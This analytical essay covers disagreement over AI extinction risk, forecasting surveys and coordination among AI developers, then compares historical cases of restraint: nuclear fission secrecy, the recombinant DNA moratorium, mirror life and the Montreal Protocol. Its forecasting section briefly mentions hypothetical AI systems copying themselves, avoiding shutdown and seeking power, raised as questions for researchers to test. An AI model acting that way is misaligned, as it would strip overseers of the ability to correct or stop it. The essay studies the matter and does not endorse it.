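The first three examples come from a comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and broadly agree about what today's technology can do. Koçak and colleagues see the wider debate as a dispute between "design" and "emergence". Many optimists think of AI as something engineers build, without the drives that evolution gave to animals, and expect that its makers can control it. Many pessimists think its abilities and failures will emerge in ways nobody can foresee.

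Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, so the models seem to have extracted the speakers' arguments accurately. Podcast guests may still leave out their real reasons, and they talk mostly about technology, which could make conflicts over values look rarer than they are. A government choosing between national power and global safety might disagree with its rivals about values far more than these speakers disagree with each other.

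Koçak and colleagues suggest that new evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts, while research and well-designed tests can narrow causal ones. Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for such evidence by identifying cruxes, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said they would take real demonstrations more seriously than theory. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without such demonstrations. Yet the participants' answers implied that resolving this question would, on average, narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

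Even a good crux does little to resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute gives two examples to show how informative the better questions were. In one, a concerned person at 25% thinks there is a one in five chance of news that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. In the other, a sceptic at 1% thinks there is a one in five chance of news that would raise their estimate to 3.4%, and otherwise it would fall to 0.4%. If each got the news that moves them towards the other, they would end up at 6.2% and 3.4%, but neither expects that, and the more likely answers would push them further apart.

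The two groups would also change their minds in response to different evidence. For the concerned participants, the most informative questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. For the sceptics, they were about new lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Progress in alignment research could therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views. People often bring up AI's near-term economic effects and many of its abilities, but evidence about these turned out to matter little to either group. This fits the LEAP results, where forecasters came to expect more powerful AI without becoming clearly more pessimistic.

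Most of the disagreement was about a more distant future, as the groups' median answers show.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years, including extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |

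Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they gave similar chances of some severe harm over a thousand years. They disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Evidence gathered before 2030 can help with parts of this disagreement. Researchers can test whether existing systems resist shutdown or pursue power, and see whether progress is gradual. Governments' reactions to early incidents give some idea of how they might react to later ones. But the behaviour of today's models may be a poor guide to a system far more capable than any person, and nobody can safely test whether such a system could kill everyone. If governments delay a treaty until sceptics and worriers agree on these questions,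 they could act too late.

### Who would act on an estimate

The collaboration also gave some hope for coordination, because many sceptics regarded their own low estimates as worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. In the three-zone illustration of racing, which scores a catastrophe as 0 points, an actor who puts the risk at 0.12% prefers a joint race to joint restraint. If a catastrophe instead counted as a loss of more than about 4,100 points, some 80 times the value of a safe joint race, the same actor would prefer joint restraint. To predict what someone would do, we therefore need to know how much they care about the outcome as well as their risk estimate.

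People who work at the same company and share the same fear about AI can still act differently. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Leaders of AI companies often acknowledge a sizable risk but continue, arguing that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) replies that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. A survey that recorded only probability estimates would group the person who resigned with the colleagues who stayed, and perhaps with the chief executive.

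Surveys of individuals also don't show what their organisations would do. Sacher and colleagues note that the staff's answers are not Anthropic's plans or official forecasts. A few executives and directors decide whether a company pauses, and a survey that pooled their answers with more than a thousand others would not show what they think. The problem is worse for governments, because the public, the experts and the officials who would sign a treaty are mostly different people.

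Restraint also depends on what each actor believes about the others. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is probably because if someone they trust changed their mind, that would suggest important new evidence had appeared. People deciding whether to hold back have another reason to watch their peers, because they need to predict what those peers will do.

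Survey answers about other people's beliefs are easy to misread. An early LEAP question asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress. Someone who is 60% sure of slow progress might expect nearly everyone to choose that scenario once the facts are in, so the predicted percentage is not the probability that the forecaster assigns to the scenario. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error in how it had presented these answers.

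A survey aimed at coordination could ask senior staff at each frontier developer for their own risk estimate, their guess at their rivals' estimates, and the chance that their company would pause if its rivals did. If two companies were both worried but underestimated each other's worry, publishing the answers could make restraint more likely. But the staff would know their answers could have this effect, so a company that wanted its rivals to slow down would have a reason to exaggerate its fear and its willingness to pause.

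## Historical cases of scientists agreeing to hold back research

Like AI developers, scientists in other fields have disagreed about whether their own research could lead to disaster, and any one laboratory could go ahead regardless. Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission results secret in 1939, biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974, and since 2024 a group of researchers has been trying to stop anyone from building bacteria out of mirror-image molecules.

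### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, it would cause a chain reaction, which might be used for power or for bombs. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money, because he had patented the idea.

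By 1939 Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi thought it unlikely that uranium would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and when Szilard first suggested secrecy, he answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, that a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard prompted most of the early efforts to restrict publication. American-born physicists were not used to thinking of their science as a weapon.

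On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He added that he might send a cable if physicists in America decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when the French published their discovery that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

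The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They estimated that each split released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication a basic duty of science, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to wait.

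On 31 March one of Szilard's allies, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Szilard's group brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers. Like Fermi, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan without sharing Szilard's estimate of the risk. He doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that secrecy would work.

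Joliot and his colleagues replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because the American press had already reported neutrons from a laboratory in Washington. Szilard answered that these were a different and harmless kind of neutron, and that the Washington group had promised to cooperate. Joliot cabled back that he would publish. Later that month, he explained in a letter, now in the correspondence of Joliot and Szilard, that he agreed in principle but that any agreement had to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question.

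If Joliot meant what he said, he was in an assurance game, but he had little reason to trust the others. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks the French might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The French also had a lot to lose, because they hoped to develop nuclear power and might not get the money if others published first. They thought a bomb would need tons of uranium and was many years away, if it was possible at all. The decision therefore fell to the group that was least worried, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

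In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to their education ministry and war office. Official research programmes followed in both countries. Weart writes that the plan came "within an inch of success" and calls its failure disastrous.

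Even a successful agreement to hold back nuclear research might only have delayed progress. By February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each worked out, without publishing it, that a nuclear reactor was possible with the right materials.

After war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, while American scientists mostly carried on. The American government left the matter to the scientists, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that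 could also undergo fission. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process, not realizing that it was relevant to fission.

Their article brought protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a plan much like Weisskopf's to journal editors. Editors would send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which would circulate the sensitive ones privately and publish them later with their original dates. This time the editors and leading scientists agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled everything that Americans published on fission. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit's plan also needed fewer people to cooperate than Weisskopf's had in 1939, since scientists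 in the other leading countries had already stopped publishing on fission.

The most famous result that the Americans withheld concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In early 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked him to. German scientists later concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

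Historians have questioned how much the graphite error mattered. Mark Walker, who has studied the German project, points out that at least one German physicist traced the problem to impurities. The army chose heavy water partly because very pure graphite looked too expensive. In early 1942 the army concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. The American figure would have corrected the German measurement, but the army might still have made both decisions.

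The American physicists hid their results to win a race, but they kept working, so their secrecy was not restraint. The process described in Turner's unpublished paper led to the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA that multiplies inside another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They called the product recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

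In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. One was adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not already have them. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique and had more to lose than most by waiting. Biologists generally observed the moratorium, which was narrow and due for review at an international meeting a few months later.

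About 150 people, most of them biologists, attended that meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They had almost no direct evidence about the danger. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates arguing on both sides. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without new restrictions. According to Campos, the participants started setting guidelines only after lawyers raised legal liability.

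The scientists agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary laboratory bench, riskier work needed sealed cabinets, filtered air and restricted entry, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait.

The participants could apply this rule without agreeing on the probability of harm. One biologist might have put the chance that a tumour-virus experiment would start an epidemic at one in a thousand, and another at one in a billion. Both could still agree that the experiment was riskier than moving genes between two harmless bacteria and so needed more protection. The participants still had to bargain over how much protection each level should provide. The sceptics could accept strict levels more easily because they expected later evidence to justify relaxing them.

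Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, also urged his colleagues at the meeting to use bacteria that could not survive if they escaped, and the meeting backed the idea. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built a strain of *E. coli* that needed two chemicals it could not make. One was diaminopimelic acid, a cell-wall component that is scarce in the human gut. Without it, the growing bacteria burst. Bile salts also killed them. Curtiss named the strain χ1776, after the bicentenary of American independence.

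In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules that combined four levels of physical containment with three levels of biological containment. The rules required that no more than one in 100 million bacteria like Curtiss's be able to keep the added DNA alive in conditions like those outside the laboratory. A weakened strain let researchers do some experiments in a simpler laboratory, so even a biologist who saw no danger had a reason to use it. However, the strain grew slowly and was difficult to work with.

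Further evidence was mostly reassuring. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with added genes. Another team put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were much less able to infect mice than the virus itself. Curtiss, who had been one of the more worried biologists, told the NIH in 1977 that he no longer saw a danger in such work with weakened *E. coli*. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Scientists' estimates of the risk converged three or four years after they had agreed on what to do.

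Commercial pressure came after the main decisions. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the technique had no practical applications yet but was expected to have significant ones. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The NIH's rules applied only to research it funded, and private companies followed them voluntarily.

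Critics have objected that scientists decided for everyone else. Campos says that the talks at Asilomar were mainly technical and left out the people the technology would affect. Some of those people soon demanded a say, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of local residents reviewed the experiments before they could resume.

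The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up a secret programme to make germs more dangerous through genetic engineering. An agreement among academic biologists to prevent accidents could not stop a state from developing such weapons.

### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Scientists at a 2019 workshop in Virginia were excited by the idea of making one. Doing so might reveal something about the origin of life and produce drugs that last longer in the body. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation then gave $4 million to a group that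 wanted to build mirror cells.

Five years later, several of these scientists were trying to stop the project. Ornes traces the change to Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who received funding from Open Philanthropy in 2019 to study biological risks. In 2022, Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none and asked other specialists, who could not reassure him. In late 2023 and early 2024, a larger group hypothesized that mirror cells would threaten human existence and invited experts to disprove it.

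The experts had different parts of the evidence. Chemists did not know how close biologists were to building cells from scratch, and biologists did not know that chemists could make such large mirror molecules. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, says no immunologist was in the room in 2019. As in the earlier coin-toss example, exchanging risk estimates would probably not have revealed the danger.

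*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) presented the group's conclusions in *Science*. The 38 authors, most of whom had been sceptical at first, argued that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise germs by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so their mirror versions could probably grow in the wild. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

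Some of the authors were arguing against their own work, which makes their warning more credible. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had shared the 2019 grant, and Glass said that 20 years of his research could be setting the world up for a catastrophe. Some have since helped found a nonprofit devoted to the risk, which gives them some interest in keeping it in the news.

Adamala and colleagues proposed that nobody should do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders should refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, which would be enough to build a cell. They asked for no new limits on ordinary research into mirror molecules. Chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror cell, so the proposal keeps most of the medical benefit.

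They considered a weakened mirror bacterium, the equivalent of Curtiss's strain, but rejected it because it might evolve a way around its weakness, and once it existed, someone else could fairly easily engineer the safeguards out. Even a very good safeguard might not be enough. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so the NIH's old standard of one survivor in 100 million would leave 10,000 alive. That many weakened *E. coli* in a river are harmless, but mirror bacteria might multiply because they would have few natural enemies.

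Other scientists think the danger is much smaller. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that some short mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should still work. He expects mirror organisms to be less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to humanity. Experiments on a living mirror bacterium would settle much of this dispute, but researchers would have to make one first. They can still test how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is offering grants for this work.

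In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, the biologist Ting Zhu (2025) accepts that nobody should create anything that endangers human health, but objects mainly that a moratorium on basic research is premature. Zhu's laboratory needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, and is still years from finishing. Zhu suggests waiting to regulate until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make and there would still be time to act.

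Under this conditional rule, the warning may come too late. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the *Science* paper, told BBC Science Focus that if the line sits just before the final bad outcome, crossing it even slightly puts the world at risk. Adamala would draw the line at the mirror ribosome because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build a mirror ribosome because it could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. Nearly everyone in the dispute can accept "no mirror organisms" as a clear line, but no earlier stopping point is as obvious.

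The agreement not to build mirror cells remains informal. Adamala said in 2025 that virtually everyone in the small field who had wanted to build them had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have refused to finance work towards a mirror organism. Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium by February 2026. BBC Science Focus reported in July that no known group was working to create mirror organisms. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) put the technology perhaps 10 to 30 years away and described policy discussions as still emerging.

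### Actors, money and the ease of defection

| | Fission | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors able to defect | A few laboratories in several countries | Many laboratories, later companies | A few specialised groups, none known to be trying |
| Commercial stakes | Hopes of nuclear power | Small in 1974, large within a few years | Small for organisms, larger for mirror molecules |
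| What defection took | Publishing one paper | An experiment with fairly ordinary equipment | Many years of expensive work |
| What the scientists gave up | Publication | Some experiments, for a limited time | A distant goal |
| Result | Failed in 1939, worked within the United States in 1940 | Widely observed, then relaxed | Holding so far, with no serious test |

Whether scientists succeed in holding back research depends on more than the number of actors. Recombinant DNA had far more potential defectors than fission, but the moratorium held because it was short and most of them gave up little. Agreement would probably have been harder in 1978, when companies were competing to make insulin. Scientists are trying to reach agreement on mirror life at least a decade before anyone could defect, while few people would have to give anything up and those people can still find other work.

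Frontier AI developers are also few, but they have rivals close behind them, so their position is more like Joliot's in 1939. They have far more money at stake than he did, and they can defect in secret, whereas Joliot defected by publishing. An AI version of the Asilomar rule would match security and testing to the estimated danger of each model. Developers would have to agree on which models are more dangerous, even if they disagreed about how dangerous the worst one was.

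Anyone who looks only at encouraging cases will overestimate scientists' ability to hold back research. In 1949 a committee of senior scientists, including Fermi, advised the American government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to continue. In 2015 an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced the birth of gene-edited twins.

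Asilomar is an uncertain success. The feared epidemics never came, but later evidence suggests that they would have been unlikely even without rules, so nobody knows whether the agreement would have held against a serious danger. The historical record would also omit any success in which scientists recognised a danger early and kept it secret for good.

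## Historical cases of agreement on a safer product or a common standard

The physicists and biologists in the last section asked their colleagues to stop doing something. People who disagree about a danger may find it easier to agree on a replacement, such as a safer chemical or a stronger cipher, because the sceptics lose less by switching than by stopping. Governments did this to protect the ozone layer, and cryptographers have done it twice. Computer engineers also settled on one way of connecting networks, for reasons that had little to do with safety, and that standard spread with almost nobody enforcing it.

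### Estimates of ozone loss, 1974 to 1985

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy this ozone. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

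*The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in *Reason* magazine, reports that Molina and Rowland predicted an ozone loss of 7% to 13% over the next 100 years. Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980) and a chronology called *Additional Dates of Interest* report that the US National Academy of Sciences then changed its own estimate of the eventual loss several times.

| Year of the Academy's report | Predicted eventual loss of ozone |
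|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

*Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, explains that the swings came largely from better laboratory measurements and chemical reactions that earlier models had left out. A British government report had already warned around 1980 that scientists understood too little for such figures to mean much.

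The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but European governments rejected that approach. Pressure to do more eased as estimates of ozone loss fell. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, stopped paying for research into substitutes in the early 1980s. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to study the ozone layer and share information, but they could not agree on any limits for CFCs.

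Two months later, a British team led by Joe Farman reported that about 40% of the ozone over Antarctica had vanished in the southern spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", because the models left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the polar stratosphere. *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008) treats the episode as a warning that scientific learning can mislead policymakers when researchers combine a few observations with a simplified model. The estimates had converged on a low number, but they all came from similar models that left out the same reactions.

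### One assessment for everyone

While the ozone estimates kept changing, any government or company could cite the one that suited it. Robert Watson, a leading organiser of the ozone assessments, describes in an interview introduced by Gibson (2015) how people came to think that policy could not progress without a single international assessment. Scientists from several countries produced one in 1985.

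For the chapter on predictions, Johnston and Kaufman's panel gave six research groups the same scenarios and chemical reaction rates, but each group modelled the atmosphere in its own way. One was at DuPont, and the others were at Harvard, an American government laboratory, a private research firm and institutes in Belgium and West Germany. If CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 level indefinitely, the models predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5% to 7%, or 6% to 9% if they allowed for changes in temperature.

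The groups agreed less in other scenarios. In one with more methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide as well as more chlorine, results from four models ranged from a gain of 0.2% to a loss of 5.2%. Because all the groups had started with the same scenarios and reaction rates, the exercise showed that these differences came from how each group modelled the atmosphere. DuPont also had less reason to dismiss the other groups' results because its own scientist had run the same test.

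### Why DuPont changed its position

In the 1970s DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and it argued for years that governments should wait for that research. In September 1986 it announced its support for a worldwide limit. Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC business, wrote in DuPont's position statement that the uncertainties remained large and that existing emissions posed no immediate hazard.

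Glas gave two main reasons for the change. CFC production had started growing again, and all the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times their existing level and stayed there. He also thought the main scientific questions could take decades to answer. Waiting had seemed reasonable while sales were flat and an answer seemed close. Because the predicted loss depended on higher emissions, DuPont could support a limit without deciding that its existing sales were dangerous.

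DuPont also had commercial reasons to support restrictions on CFCs, which Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, consider decisive. The two main CFCs had become barely profitable, partly because the spray-can ban had left American factories with spare capacity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were available. If governments restricted CFCs, customers could absorb the increase, because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont also feared that the United States would otherwise pass a stricter law, leaving European companies free to keep producing CFCs.

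DuPont had already done some of the technical work. According to Dialogue Earth, it patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980. In 1986 Glas said that companies could sell substitutes in volume within about five years with the right incentives. This made a treaty look affordable, and the prospect of one made the substitutes worth developing. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) criticises accounts in which governments make the rules and companies merely adapt to them.

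European producers suspected that DuPont wanted a limit because it had made a technical breakthrough. At first, they accepted only a limit that left room for some growth. As in the earlier example of two AI labs, the warning was less persuasive because the company giving it stood to gain.

### A treaty before the explanation

On 16 September 1987, the day governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, an American research aircraft flew south from Chile into the ozone hole. Its instruments found the least ozone where there was the most chlorine monoxide, a chemical that forms when chlorine destroys ozone. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, counts these measurements among the most compelling evidence that industrial chemicals were involved in the ozone loss.

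The negotiators did not have this evidence. Later that month, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Antarctica's Ozone Shield Shrinks to Thinnest Ever* that the hole had baffled scientists since 1985. Scientists settled the question of its cause at a meeting in Colorado in May 1988, after which, according to *Ozone Depletion at the Poles*, the data left "no doubt" that CFCs were mainly responsible. Eighteen years after the treaty, when the dangers were no longer speculative, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, told the US Senate that it had imposed substantial short-term costs to protect people against "speculative future dangers" (Benedick, 2005).

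The original text, UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), required members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below it from mid-1998. The United States had at first wanted a 95% cut.

The larger cut would go ahead automatically unless two-thirds of the voting members, accounting for at least two-thirds of all members' consumption, decided otherwise. A member that expected new research to show CFCs were harmless would have to persuade most of the others to stop the cut. The members also had to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. A two-thirds majority accounting for at least half of consumption could tighten the limits, and its decision would bind those who had voted against it.

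Sceptics and worriers could both accept this arrangement because each side could expect the reviews to go its way. The worriers turned out to be right. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Three weeks after its chairman said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. A later version of the treaty text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

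### How the trade rules worked

A country that stayed outside the treaty would still benefit from a healthier ozone layer, and it could sell CFCs to everyone else. To prevent this, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They also agreed to list products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those from non-members. A non-member could avoid the bans by proving that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

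These rules made membership more attractive as more countries joined. In a simple example, each of 100 similar countries would lose 10 units by giving up CFCs, and each country outside the treaty loses 0.2 units of trade for every member. With 20 members, a selfish country stays out because it loses only 4 units by doing so. With 60 members, it would lose 12, so it joins. Above 50 members, the trade rules have turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The negotiators also set a high starting point by having the treaty take effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

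India was planning to expand its CFC industry and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. It signed in 1992, after its potential export market had shrunk and richer members had promised to help pay for the change, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Developing countries that used little CFC also had ten extra years to comply. Brack notes that the negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade rules were mainly meant to make countries join or to stop factories moving to countries outside the treaty. The treaty now has 198 parties and is the first United Nations treaty that every country has ratified, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*.

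### Experts or incentives?

The political scientist Peter Haas gives much of the credit for the international agreement on CFCs to an "epistemic community". This is a network of experts, often from several countries, who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) describes how atmospheric scientists and concerned officials gathered evidence on CFCs, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies.

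Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to make cooperation serve those interests. Most environmental treaties fail to do this and barely change what states do. The Montreal Protocol is one of the few successes.

In 1979 American experts predicted a 16.5% loss of ozone, and no treaty followed. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC use, even though the central forecast in the joint assessment was about half the 1979 figure. A rising risk estimate therefore cannot explain the agreement. By then a profitable substitute had emerged, but the ozone hole had also been discovered and everyone shared an assessment for the first time, so the timing alone does not show which of these changes led to the agreement.

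DuPont's reversal in March 1988 is better evidence for Haas. The scientific evidence changed in those three weeks, while the price of substitutes and the trade rules did not. A DuPont scientist who had sat on the panel that produced the new evidence recommended the phase-out to managers as soon as the panel's report came out. But Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had effectively chosen its future in 1986. Its executives also knew that the report would lead to faster regulation, so the new evidence changed their incentives as well as their beliefs.

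The experts probably had the most influence on governments' decisions to negotiate and to tighten the limits so quickly. Their influence is a weaker explanation for India, which joined when staying out became expensive. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed political support, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. But one successful treaty is not enough evidence to tell whether it would have failed if any one of the three had been missing.

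Sunstein (2019) points out that greenhouse gases, like CFCs, stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and that no country can solve climate change or ozone depletion alone. Governments have had a shared scientific assessment of climate change since 1990, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Coal, oil and gas are much more important to the world economy than CFCs were, and their producers could not expect to earn more by selling a replacement.

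Trade rules are also harder to use when almost every product depends on fossil fuels. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries. Barrett told Inside Climate News that when India announced in 2015 that it would double its coal production, the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders". Agreement about the risk may have been necessary for the ozone treaty, but the climate case shows that it is not enough.

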